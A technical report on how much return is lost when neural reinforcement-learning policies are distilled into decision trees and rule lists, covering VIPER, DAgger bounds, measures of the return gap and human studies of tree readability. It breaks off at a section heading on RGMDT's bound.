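# How much return is lost when neural reinforcement learning policies are distilled into decision trees and rule lists

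## Tree policies and how lost return is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring more numerical reward in each situation. The program is now usually a neural network, and nobody can trace by hand how its thousands of weights turn a situation into an action. One remedy is distillation, in which an engineer records what the trained network (the teacher) does in each situation and fits a decision tree or a list of if-then rules (the student) to the record. A person can read a small student from top to bottom, and software can prove statements about it. However, the student often collects less reward than the teacher, and this shortfall is called the return gap.

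### States, actions and return

Cart-pole is the standard small test problem. A pole is hinged to a cart that can move left or right along a track. The state consists of the cart's position x and velocity v, the pole's angle θ from upright, and its angular velocity ω. The usual version has two actions, pushing the cart left or pushing it right. Each time step with the pole still up earns one point, and the episode ends when the pole falls or time runs out. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) tests VIPER, an algorithm it introduces for distilling networks into trees, on a version where a perfect score is 200.

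A policy π is a function that takes a state and gives an action. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, write the quantity that training should maximise as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ],

where R is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is the return. With γ = 1 the return on cart-pole is simply the average number of steps before the pole falls, and most published scores are plain averages of this kind over 100 episodes or so.

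Distillation also uses two further quantities. The state value V(s) is the return a policy can expect from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action from s is a and the policy takes over afterwards. Suppose 120 steps remain and the pole is nearly upright. Then V is 120 for a good policy, and Q is also 120 for either push, because the next push can correct a poor one. If the pole instead leans to the right and is swinging further right, a push to the right may still save it (Q = 120), while a push to the left lets it fall six steps later (Q = 6). States where one wrong action loses much of the remaining reward are called critical states. A tree that can make only a few distinctions should make them in these states.

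### Trees, rule lists and their size

A tree policy starts at the root and applies one test after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. Here is a small one for cart-pole, with invented thresholds. Positive θ means the pole leans right, and positive ω means it is swinging right.

```
ω ≤ −0.3 ?
├── yes: push left
└── no:  ω ≤ 0.3 ?
         ├── no:  push right
         └── yes: θ ≤ 0 ?
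                  ├── yes: push left
                  └── no:  push right
```

The same policy as a rule list, in which the first matching rule decides:

1. If ω ≤ −0.3, push left.
2. If ω > 0.3, push right.
3. If θ ≤ 0, push left.
4. Otherwise, push right.

The translation is this direct because the tree has one long branch. In a bushier tree, each leaf needs its own rule listing every test on the path to it.

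Depth is the largest number of tests between the root and a leaf, so the example has depth 3. It has three tests, four leaves and seven nodes in all. Any binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes. Depth gives only a ceiling:

| Depth | Leaves, at most | Tests, at most | All nodes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
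| 5 | 32 | 31 | 63 |

Real trees can have far fewer leaves than their depth allows. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees of depth 15 with about 1,801 leaves, out of a possible 32,768.

The conversion between nodes and leaves matters because papers count nodes differently. Bastani and colleagues count both tests and leaves, so their "3 nodes" are one test and two leaves. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists trees of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 nodes and appears to count only tests, since one of its one-node trees averages 70.4 points on cart-pole. A single leaf would always push the cart the same way, and the pole would drop almost at once. A "63-node" tree therefore has 32 leaves under the first convention and 64 under the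 second. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) lists trees of 4 to 128 nodes and sets the maximum number of leaves at twice the number of nodes, which fits neither convention.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, call the precise size limit for a readable tree debatable and settle on depth 3. In this report, "readable size" means depth 5 or less, so at most 32 leaves. This cutoff is a working convention for sorting results and is separate from the evidence on what readers can understand.

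Trees with the same node count can also differ in what their nodes contain. The tests above are axis-aligned, meaning that each compares one state variable with one threshold. This is the usual kind, and *MAVIPER* (2022), an extension of VIPER to several agents, uses it. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of variables, for instance θ + 0.5ω ≤ 0. On cart-pole, that single test checks whether the pole is, on balance, leaning or swinging to the right. Its boundary is slanted, so axis-aligned tests can only approximate it in steps. A leaf can be constant, giving a fixed action, or linear, computing the action from the state, which suits tasks where the action is a force of any strength. Bastani and colleagues distilled a cart-pole controller of this type, with one axis-aligned test and two linear leaves, and it scored the full 200.

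Richer nodes make a tree harder to read, so two trees with the same number of nodes can differ greatly in readability. For Walker2d, a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables and 6 action dimensions, a constant leaf holds 6 numbers, while a linear leaf holds 6 × 18 = 108 if each action dimension has 17 weights and an offset.

### Why anyone accepts a loss

People accept a worse score because, unlike a network, a tree can be read if it is small, edited, and verified in a reasonable time. For example, Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a toy version of the video game Pong, and a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The unrepaired tree had a perfect average score, so a return gap of zero does not prove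 that a student is sound. For the full Atari game, measuring how far a state can change before the action changes took under 3 seconds per state with a 769-node tree. With a neural network, the same measurement took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and exceeded its one-hour limit on the fifth.

These benefits place different limits on tree size. A solver can handle a tree with 769 nodes, but a person cannot. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction, noting that one can always look up the rules that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but no human can carry out the computation unaided. A larger tree can therefore recover lost return when the policy only needs to be verified, but it is not an option when a person needs to read the policy.

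### Four ways to report the gap

The return gap is J(teacher) − J(student) on the same task. *RGMDT* (2024) uses the same term and presents a tree-extraction method with a proven upper bound on the gap. Papers report the gap in at least four ways, which can make the same result look quite different.

The simplest measure of lost return is the raw difference between the teacher's return and the tree's. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' teacher policy earned 4,189 and their tree of 9,757 nodes earned 4,014, a gap of 175 points. A raw gap means little unless the reader knows the task, since 175 points would be nearly all of the return on cart-pole.

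A percentage of the teacher's return, such as the 95.8% that the half-cheetah tree kept, is meaningful only if zero is a meaningful baseline, though it looks easier to compare across tasks. Suppose a teacher scores −100, its student scores −150, and a policy that acts at random scores −1,200. The student has "150% of the teacher's return" despite doing worse than the teacher. The problem is milder in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A student that scores 0 has drawn the match but kept 0% of a perfect teacher's return.

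Normalised return repairs this by putting the random policy at 0 and the teacher at 1:

(J(student) − J(random)) / (J(teacher) − J(random)).

In the invented case that is 1,050/1,100, or about 95%. The correction can also go against the student. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues measured 16.57 for the teacher, 15.42 for a tree that simply imitated it, and 8.45 for random actions. The tree kept 93% of the teacher's return, but random driving already earns half of that return, and on the normalised scale the tree is at 86%. (Their reported spreads are 6 to 7 points around both the teacher's mean and the tree's, so neither percentage deserves much precision.)

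Normalised return is unstable when the teacher barely beats random play, because the denominator is then tiny. Bad fitting can push scores below 0, but Vos and Verwer point out that even the best small tree may do worse than acting at random, because it has few leaves and so few distinct actions. They also assign a score of 1 to the optimal policy, whereas others assign it to the teacher. The two scales agree in their experiments, where the teacher is optimal, but not in general.

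Lastly, some papers report only whether a student "solves" the task by reaching a threshold return. Kohler and colleagues (2025) use 490 for a longer version of cart-pole and −400 for Pendulum. The choice of threshold is partly subjective. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the default was 3,800, but the available teacher earned only 2,200, so they lowered the threshold to 2,000. A pass then means only that the student earned at least 2,000, and any loss above that threshold goes unreported.

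### Two sources of loss

A poor student has two possible explanations. Perhaps no tree of that size could do better, or perhaps a better tree exists and the algorithm missed it. Writing "best tree" for the tree of the given size with the highest return,

return gap = [J(teacher) − J(best tree)] + [J(best tree) − J(student)].

The first bracket is the representation loss and the second the extraction loss. They call for different cures. A larger tree or richer splits can reduce representation loss, while extraction loss calls for a better algorithm at the same size. (Methods that train a soft, differentiable tree and then harden it can also lose return in the conversion.)

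Vos and Verwer report results that separate the two losses in Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. On the 16-cell version, where an optimal teacher scores 1, VIPER's depth-3 tree scored 0.67. An exact solver found a depth-3 tree that scored 0.96 and proved that no other depth-3 tree does better. The size limit therefore accounts for only 0.04 of the total loss of 0.33, and the other 0.29 is extraction loss. Such a proof requires a small state space and knowledge of every transition probability. For Atari games and simulated robots, nobody knows the best return that a tree of a given size can reach, so the published figure is the sum of the two losses.

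Extraction loss can arise even when representation loss is zero and the teacher is optimal. Kohler and colleagues give the example of a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. A tree with one test can represent an optimal policy that goes right in the left column and down in the right column. Every action is equally good at the goal, so an optimal teacher may go left there. The teacher then uses three different actions, but a tree with one test can use only two. The extracted tree may therefore go right in the left column and left in the right column, in which case an agent that starts at the top left moves back and forth between the two upper cells forever. When Kohler and colleagues broke the teacher's ties at random instead of in a fixed order, VIPER almost always found the optimal tree.

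Extraction loss is never negative, because no student beats the best tree of its own size. Representation loss and the gap are also zero or more if the teacher is optimal, but trained teachers may not be, so both can be negative. On Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its tip up to a target height, Li and colleagues' teacher averaged −102.0, and one of their methods produced trees with a single test that averaged −79.0, a gap of −23 points. The best one-test tree is at least as good as those, so the representation loss is −23 or lower, sampling error aside. A negative gap mostly reflects a suboptimal teacher. Kohler and colleagues also found tasks in their 2025 study where a simpler student did no worse or even earned more, and they suggest that simplicity acts as a regulariser, a restraint that can help a policy generalise.

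### Agreement with the teacher is not return

Many papers report fidelity alongside return or instead of it. Farooq and Iqbal define fidelity as the share of held-out states in which the tree and the network choose the same action, and their trees for simulated drones reach 97.9%. This figure cannot be converted into lost return, because fidelity counts every state equally. A single disagreement in a critical state can ruin a whole episode, while a hundred in other states may have no effect. One mistake can also lead the tree into states that the network never visited and the held-out set does not contain.

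Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to return. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a prize of T points. For T = 30, a student that always walks left agrees with the teacher about 97% of the time but earns nothing because it misses the turn. A student that always walks right agrees only about 3% of the time but reaches another prize at the far end, worth less than one point below T. The theory of VIPER relates wrong actions to lost return mathematically. Something similar happened on Pong, where Li and colleagues compared two sets of distilled trees with what they describe as equivalent fidelity, and one scored 21.0 and the other −7.6.

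Return is the right measure when the tree will replace the network, and a student that disagrees with a mediocre teacher may be an improvement. Fidelity is still the right measure when the network stays in control and the tree only explains it or stands in for it during verification, because a disagreement is then an error even if it earns more return. Farooq and Iqbal used trees for verification. They proved safety properties of the trees, then ran the original networks in simulation to see whether the properties carried over, and the probabilities differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

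## How large a tree people can read

Measuring the loss at readable sizes requires knowing how large a tree people can read. Authors have often taken this for granted. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that earlier work presented tree policies as easier to understand than black boxes without any experiment on people. Several groups have since run such experiments. Most compare a tree of fixed size with another format, such as a network or a paragraph of text, so they can show that a small tree is readable but not how large a tree can get before people can no longer read it.

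### Trees against a network on cart-pole

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants traced five states by hand and predicted the action, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" from 1 to 7. The researchers also timed them.

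The network was a simplified one. Silva and colleagues gave it binary weights and removed the nonlinear steps, so that participants could do the arithmetic. When they showed people the real network afterwards, people consistently said they would have abandoned the task. The simplification therefore helped the network, which still did worse on both measures:

| Measure | Do the three formats differ? | Tree against network | Rule list against network |
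|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | F(2,28) = 19.12 | t = 6.02 | t = 4.24 |
| Completion time | Q(2) = 26 | z = −4.07 | z = −5.23 |

Positive t means higher ratings than the network, negative z means shorter times, and every p-value is below 0.0001. Silva and colleagues report no test comparing the tree with the rule list, so the study gives no reason to prefer either. They also don't report how many predictions were correct, and a participant who quickly reached the wrong leaf would have improved the tree's time.

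The text does not state how large the tree was. The trained trees had between 2 and 32 leaves, so it had at most 32. An appendix gives two leaves as the best size for cart-pole, but it also mentions two redundant tests in the full cart-pole tree, which is inconsistent because a tree with two leaves has only one test.

### Studies of driving policies

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, measured how often people correctly predicted what a simulated car would do next. The 231 online participants watched eight-second clips of the car on a three-lane highway and answered four questions from the clips alone. They then repeated the task with a description of the car's policy in one of four formats: a decision tree, ordinary prose, simplified and indented prose, or a program of if-else statements.

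Readers of the tree answered 1.14 more of the four questions correctly than readers of ordinary prose, and 1.26 more than readers of simplified prose. A second score, which can range from −8 to 8, weights answers by confidence and subtracts the first-round result. Readers of the tree scored 2.5 points higher on it than readers of simplified prose. However, participants rated the simplified prose as more useful than the tree, and those with little computer science experience also predicted better with the simplified prose. People's opinion of a format is evidently a poor guide to how well they can use it, which is a reason for caution about the cart-pole ratings.

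Participants rated the program format as harder to use than the tree, although both contained the same logic, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". Layout alone can therefore make one policy harder to read than another with identical tests and leaves.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes another driving study, in which participants used a tree, a paragraph or a neural network to work out a car's acceleration and lane changes in three situations, giving six outputs per model. People found the tree and the paragraph easier to simulate and quicker to check than the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The paper suggests that fatigue may have worsened performance in later trials, which would mean that tracing even a few decisions is tiring.

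### Following one decision and taking in the whole policy

Simulatability is how well a person can work through a model by hand. Kohler and colleagues (2025) take two senses of the term from Zachary Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. One is how hard it is to reproduce the computation that leads from a given state to an action, and the other is how hard it is to read the entire policy.

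A tree's depth is the largest number of tests a reader must check to follow a single decision. Understanding the whole policy means reading every test and every leaf, so that effort depends on the leaf count. In a full tree, one more level adds a single test to each decision but doubles the number of leaves. A rule list grows differently, because a reader must check every earlier rule before reaching the one that applies.

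| Policy | Tests for one decision, at most | Tests in the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree of depth 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Full tree of depth 5 | 5 | 31 |
| Full tree of depth 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Rule list with 32 leaves | 31 | 31 |
| Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees | 15 | about 1,800 |

A limit of 32 leaves does not guarantee short decisions. But even in a long rule list, where the worst case takes many tests, a typical decision takes only a few if the first few rules cover most of the states that occur.

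Participants in the cart-pole and driving studies predicted an action in a given situation, which tested the first sense. They did not have to summarise the whole policy or find a state in which it would fail. Silva and colleagues asked people whether they understood the behaviour represented in the model, but the answers were self-assessments. The distinction also matters when comparing trees with networks. Lipton argues that a compact network can be easier to take in as a whole than a very deep tree.

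### Running time and bytes as stand-ins for readers

Human studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues use proxies for simulatability. They measure the time a policy takes to compute an action for the first sense of the term, and the policy's size in bytes for the second. They argue that counting nodes alone would not separate the two senses, because a single decision does not pass through every node.

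Running time depends heavily on the software. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trees with 64 tests took an average of 79 microseconds per action as plain Python programs, but 236 microseconds as objects in a standard machine learning library. A person tracing the tree would do roughly the same work either way.

Kohler and colleagues dealt with this by "unfolding" each policy, which means rewriting it as plain Python that performs its operations one at a time. For a linear policy on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, unfolding replaces one call to a stored model with three written-out weighted sums and two comparisons. They then ran the policies on the same processors for 100 episodes. Unfolding made differences in size show up in the measurements. Before it, policies of the same type had nearly the same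 measurements even when their parameter counts were very different.

The study compares its results with older user studies, which found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations. Ranking by running time agrees, placing trees ahead of neural networks. Ranking by size in bytes sometimes places a network ahead of a tree with a similar number of parameters, which is consistent with Lipton's argument. The study also timed a solver that verified properties of networks, and the solver took less time on networks that did well on both measures. Trees were excluded from this check because they need a different solver, so the times would not be comparable.

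This agreement covers only the rough order of model types. It doesn't convert microseconds or bytes into a person's errors or minutes, so it can't show the size at which a tree stops being readable. A person may also lose track of the logic in a long program, which doesn't happen to a processor. Plain Python is a questionable model of human reading too, because Tambwekar and colleagues' participants rated if-else programs as the hardest format to use. Neither measure shows whether a variable means anything to the reader. A test on `vertical_velocity` runs no faster than a test on `s[3]`, and the longer name can only add bytes.

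Kohler and colleagues also note that an operator may have to reread a policy at every step of an episode. They repeated the analysis with running time summed over whole episodes, and the trade-offs between reward and interpretability did not change. But an episode's length can depend on the policy, so a policy that finishes sooner would look more readable by this measure.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses leaf count, a simpler stand-in for readability, to judge how much pruning helps. It acknowledges that controlled user studies are still needed to find out whether the simplification helps people.

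### Sizes that papers call interpretable

Researchers have no agreed limit on tree size and have used words such as "interpretable", "explainable" and "compact" for trees of very different sizes. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) shows small policies, with two and three leaves, for two tasks that a person and a machine perform together. The interface included annotations to make even these trees easier to read.

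| Work | Size as stated | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* | 2 and 3 leaves | 2 and 3 |
| Vos and Verwer | depth 3 | up to 8 |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | "depth four", 15 boxes | up to 8 |
| Silva and colleagues | 2 to 32 leaves | 2 to 32 |
| *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* | 16 to 64 nodes | about 8 to 32 |
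| Kohler and colleagues (2025) | 4 to 128 nodes | up to 256 |

Two of these conversions need explaining. Tambwekar and colleagues asked people to write driving policies as trees and limited the trees to "depth four" to reduce the mental load. Their form had 15 boxes for tests and actions combined, so a full tree had seven tests and eight leaves, which is depth 3 when depth counts tests. Pilot studies had suggested that trees of this size could describe most behaviours in their two driving tasks. The programmatic trees have up to 32 leaves if "64 nodes" includes the leaves, as the description of the experiments implies, but the description of the timing experiment refers to 64 tests, which would mean 65 leaves. Each test can also be oblique, using the difference between two variables.

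### Support for depth 5 and 32 leaves

Depth 5 lies within the range that authors call interpretable, but no experiment establishes it as a limit. Doing so would require giving people trees of increasing size and recording when they start to fail, which none of the reader studies here did. Tambwekar and colleagues tested trees from the collection their participants had written, so those trees had at most eight leaves. There is reasonably good evidence that people can trace a tree of that size. The convention of calling larger trees interpretable, up to the 32 leaves possible at depth 5, rests on extrapolation.

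The risk of the extrapolation depends on what the reader needs to do. Checking a single decision takes five comparisons at depth 5 instead of three at depth 3, and a limit of depth 5 is probably too strict for that purpose. Understanding the whole policy means following 31 tests instead of 7. There is no direct evidence that people can do this, so results at depth 3 are the safer guide for that use.

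Leaf count can also overstate the size of a policy. In Silva and colleagues' full cart-pole tree, two tests made no difference to the action. In their rule list for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, many rules could never apply because an earlier rule always applied first. Removing these tests and rules loses no return because the policy's actions stay the same, so it makes sense to prune a tree before counting its leaves.

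A more serious omission is the meaning of the variables. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), one path in the LunarLander tree checks that vertical velocity is at most −0.05, angular velocity at most 0.02, and vertical velocity at most −0.1, then fires the main engine. A reader can see that the craft is falling and needs to brake. The tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man tests 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. One path checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, then takes action 7. A reader can trace this path just as easily but cannot learn from it whether a ghost is nearby. When Qian and colleagues had a language model explain the decision in words, the explanation only restated which features were above or below their thresholds.

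Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace the Ms. Pac-Man tree in four states, but the study provides little evidence of how large a tree people can read. Their text gives no accuracy figure, and the printed questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but not for feature 13, which the printed tree tests first. They also cut the printed trees to depth 3 for legibility but report returns for the full trees, so those returns don't measure how much is lost with a tree of readable size.

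The convention also applies to each tree separately. If a separate depth-5 tree controls each of a walking robot's six action dimensions, a single decision can take 30 comparisons and the whole policy can have 192 leaves. The reader must then work out what the six outputs do together. Teams of agents with one tree each raise the same problem. None of these studies tested people on several trees at once.

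## The VIPER algorithm and the theory of lost return

A tree small enough to read cannot match a network's action in every state, so a distillation method has to choose which states matter most. VIPER prioritizes states by how much return a wrong action would lose. It grew out of plain copying and a refinement called DAgger, and the theory behind those two methods explains why a few wrong actions can ruin one policy and hardly affect another.

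### From plain copying to DAgger

The simplest way to distil a network is behaviour cloning, which trains a tree as an ordinary classifier on the teacher's recorded episodes.

Classification methods rely on a model meeting the same mix of cases in use as in training. This doesn't hold for policies, because a policy's actions determine which states come next. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so its record contains few steep leans. Once the student makes an error and the pole leans further, it faces states for which it had few or no training examples, and more errors are likely. Li and colleagues cite a bound that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. If the student errs in a share ε of the teacher's states, and an episode has T steps worth at most one point each, the student loses at most T²ε points. The bound is quadratic in T because the student makes about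 Tε errors, and each can lose the reward from up to T steps.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell then introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and fit a first student to its record.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would take there, and add the pairs to all the earlier data.
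4. Fit a new student to the whole collection and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

The new labels show the student how to recover from its own mistakes, which *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) lists as the method's main advantage. Step 2 can also use a mixture of teacher and student, with the teacher's share shrinking over time. Bastani and colleagues use the teacher alone in the first round and the student alone after that. DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state on request. This is a burden for a person, but a trained network can label thousands of states in seconds.

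### How VIPER chooses its training examples

DAgger treats all wrong actions alike. VIPER follows the same loop but gives each state s a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V and Q are the teacher's values. The weight is the return at stake in one decision: what the policy would lose by taking the worst action once and then handing control back to the teacher. In the cart-pole example from the first section, the nearly upright state gets weight 0, and the state with the pole falling to the right gets 120 − 6 = 114.

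Before each fit, VIPER draws a new training set from the collected pairs, with probabilities proportional to these weights. The new set excludes the upright state and may include the falling state many times. On average, this resampling has the same effect as multiplying each error by its weight, and it lets engineers use standard tree-fitting software unchanged. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

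The fitting algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984 and builds a tree from the root down. At each node, it tries the available variables and thresholds as tests, scores how well each test separates the recorded actions, and keeps the best one. It then repeats the search on both sides of the split until it reaches the size limit or a node contains only one action. Each leaf gives the most common action among its examples.

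Li and colleagues explain why scoring tests by counting errors can fail to distinguish a useful test from a useless one. Suppose a node holds 80 states labelled "left" and 20 labelled "right". A test sends 50 of the "left" states one way and the other 50 states, 30 "left" and 20 "right", the other way. The majority on both sides is still "left", so the error count stays at 20 even though the test has isolated the states that still need work. CART commonly uses Gini impurity instead, the chance that two states drawn at random from a node (with replacement) have different labels. In this example, the average impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24, which reflects the improvement. Entropy, another common score, has the same advantage.

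One source of extraction loss is that CART never revises an early test after choosing later ones, so it can miss the best tree of a given size even with perfect training data.

Some teachers have no Q-function, such as the networks that Bastani and colleagues distilled for cart-pole and toy Pong, which output only a probability for each action. VIPER then uses the logarithm of that probability as Q(s, a). This follows maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). With two actions, a state's weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A state where the teacher is split 50–50 gets weight 0, and one where it is split 99–1 gets about 4.6. These weights measure how confident the teacher is. They match the return lost by choosing the worse action only if the teacher's probabilities follow the exponential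 formula, which ordinary policy-gradient training does not guarantee.

### The gap as a sum of value losses

VIPER's weights are related to an exact formula for the return gap. Suppose the student visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, taking action aₜ at step t of an episode of T steps. Write V*ₜ and Q*ₜ for the teacher's values at step t. The value loss of the student's action is

ℓₜ = V*ₜ(sₜ) − Q*ₜ(sₜ, aₜ).

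By definition, Q* is the reward at this step, Rₜ, plus the teacher's expected value in the next state. On average, therefore,

ℓₜ = V*ₜ(sₜ) − Rₜ − V*ₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁).

When these terms are added over the whole episode, every V* after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The last one, V*_T, is zero because no steps remain. That leaves V*₀(s₀), which is the teacher's return, minus the sum of the rewards the student collected:

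J(teacher) − J(student) = E[ Σₜ (V*ₜ(sₜ) − Q*ₜ(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

The average is over the student's episodes, so the teacher's episodes alone are not enough to compute the gap. The formula also holds for a suboptimal teacher, but some value losses can then be negative.

A worked example shows how little agreement alone reveals. Take a 200-step cart-pole task, and suppose that the student matches the teacher with probability 0.99 at every step, independently of earlier steps. If every error is fatal, the student survives t actions with probability 0.99ᵗ, and its expected return is

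1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 87.

The gap is about 113 of the 200 points. If each error instead costs half a point, the gap is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 point. Keeping the gap to 2 points when every error is fatal would take 99.99% agreement. (The errors of a real tree are not independent, since it makes the same mistake every time it returns to the same region.)

### The DAgger and Q-DAgger bounds

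Bastani and colleagues prove their theorem for Q-DAgger, a version of DAgger that multiplies each error by the weight w(s). With ε for the average error rate and ε_w for the average weighted error, the two bounds are

- DAgger: return gap ≤ u·T·ε + Õ(1)
- Q-DAgger: return gap ≤ T·ε_w + Õ(1)

Both averages are for the best student of the allowed type, on the states collected over all rounds. The formal theorem uses a smooth upper bound on the error count instead of the count itself. The remainder Õ(1) is constant apart from logarithmic factors.

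The factor u is the largest value loss that a single action can cause anywhere in the task. One critical state can make u almost as large as T, and DAgger's bound then grows with T² even if the student never errs in that state. Q-DAgger's bound instead weights each error according to the state in which it occurs.

For example, suppose the student errs 1% of the time in a 200-step task, always in states where an error reduces the return by at most half a point. In other states an error would reduce it by 199 points, but the student handles those correctly. DAgger's bound allows a gap of 199 × 200 × 0.01 = 398 points, which is useless because it exceeds the whole return. Q-DAgger's bound is 200 × 0.005 = 1 point. This advantage disappears if the student errs in the 199-point states instead, because ε_w then contains the same large factor.

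The theorem also requires a number of rounds proportional to T² times the square of the largest weight. If T and the largest weight are both 200, that product is 1.6 billion, before constants and logarithms. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds on Pong, so the theorem gives a reason to prefer weighted errors, but its guarantee does not cover the trees they trained.

### The corridor example

Bastani and colleagues' corridor, mentioned earlier, shows the difference between counting errors and adding up value losses. For T = 30, the corridor has cells numbered −9 to 9, and the walk starts at cell 0. The larger prize lies one step down from cell −8, where the teacher turns off. The smaller one, at cell 9, is worth 30 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The two students compare as follows:

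| Student | Moves that match the teacher's | Value losses along the way | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 30 at cell −8, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | α at cell 8, otherwise 0 | 30 − α |

Walking right loses nothing at first, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the larger prize in time. The loss comes only with the step into cell 9, which gives up the larger prize for the smaller one. (The figures of 97% and 3% agreement given earlier divide by the full 30 steps instead of the 10 moves.)

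The example is a good argument for value loss but a poor one for VIPER's weights. The corridor has a third action, down, which ends the walk without a prize everywhere except at cell −8. The worst action therefore loses 30 points in every cell from −8 to 8, so all of these cells get the same weight. A single-leaf tree trained with these weights would still always go left. Each state's weight is based on the loss from its worst action, but the same weight applies to every wrong action in that state, even one that loses much less.

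### Why the guarantee does not cover trees

DAgger's theorem applies when the student learns by a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds comes to match that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that any no-regret algorithm, including gradient descent, can replace the refitting step and the guarantee still holds.

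The standard no-regret results rely on a convex loss, for which every local minimum is a global minimum. A tree's loss isn't convex, because moving a threshold has no effect until it passes a recorded state, and then the loss jumps. According to Bastani and colleagues, no online learning algorithm for trees provides the guarantee DAgger needs. VIPER instead refits a tree with CART to all the data collected so far. This imitates the follow-the-leader strategy, which picks the policy with the lowest loss on all past data, but CART's greedy search may not find that policy.

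Even with a better tree-fitting algorithm, the bound can permit a large gap in return, because ε_w is the error of the best student of the allowed type. If that type is trees with at most 32 leaves, the best one may still err often in critical states. The theory therefore gives no figure for how much return a readable tree loses. The evidence that VIPER's weights help is experimental. For example, VIPER matched DAgger's Pong scores with much smaller trees.

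### Splitting on the cost of each action

Li and colleagues go further than VIPER by using the value loss of every action inside the tree-fitting algorithm. They define this loss as −A(s, a), where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage. At each node, their algorithm sums the loss over the recorded states, separately for each action. A leaf outputs the action with the lowest total. The algorithm chooses splits by applying entropy to these totals, which avoids the ties that a plain count of losses would produce.

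In the corridor, this method picks the better student. The teacher's record covers the nine cells from 0 to −8. Over those cells, going left loses 30 points in total, going down loses 240, and going right loses none. A tree with a single leaf would go right and lose only α.

However, the exact formula adds up value losses over the states that the student visits, and Li and colleagues approximate it with states collected once, from the teacher. The approximation is harmless if the tree is large enough to behave almost exactly like the teacher. On cart-pole, where the maximum return is 200, advantage-based trees with 31 tests averaged 199.2, compared with 190.0 for trees trained by plain copying. With only three tests, the advantage-based trees averaged 17.8, compared with 175.7 for plain copying.

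This collapse probably happens because the advantage is calculated as if the teacher takes over after one action. When the pole is nearly upright, a poor push loses no return because the teacher corrects it on the next step. A small tree may repeat the poor push until the pole falls, and the teacher's record contains few of the states leading up to the fall.

To remedy this, Li and colleagues add a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the teacher. With the penalty, three-test trees averaged 175.7, the same as with plain copying, and seven-test trees averaged 194.0, compared with 167.8 for plain copying. They tried five penalty sizes and kept the one with the best returns, which biases the results somewhat in the method's favour. In a commercial fighting game with about 200 state variables, the penalised trees averaged 195.2, compared with 187.7 for plain copying and 194.2 for the teacher.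 These differences are smaller than the reported spreads of 12 to 19 points.

### RGMDT's bound for a given number of leaves

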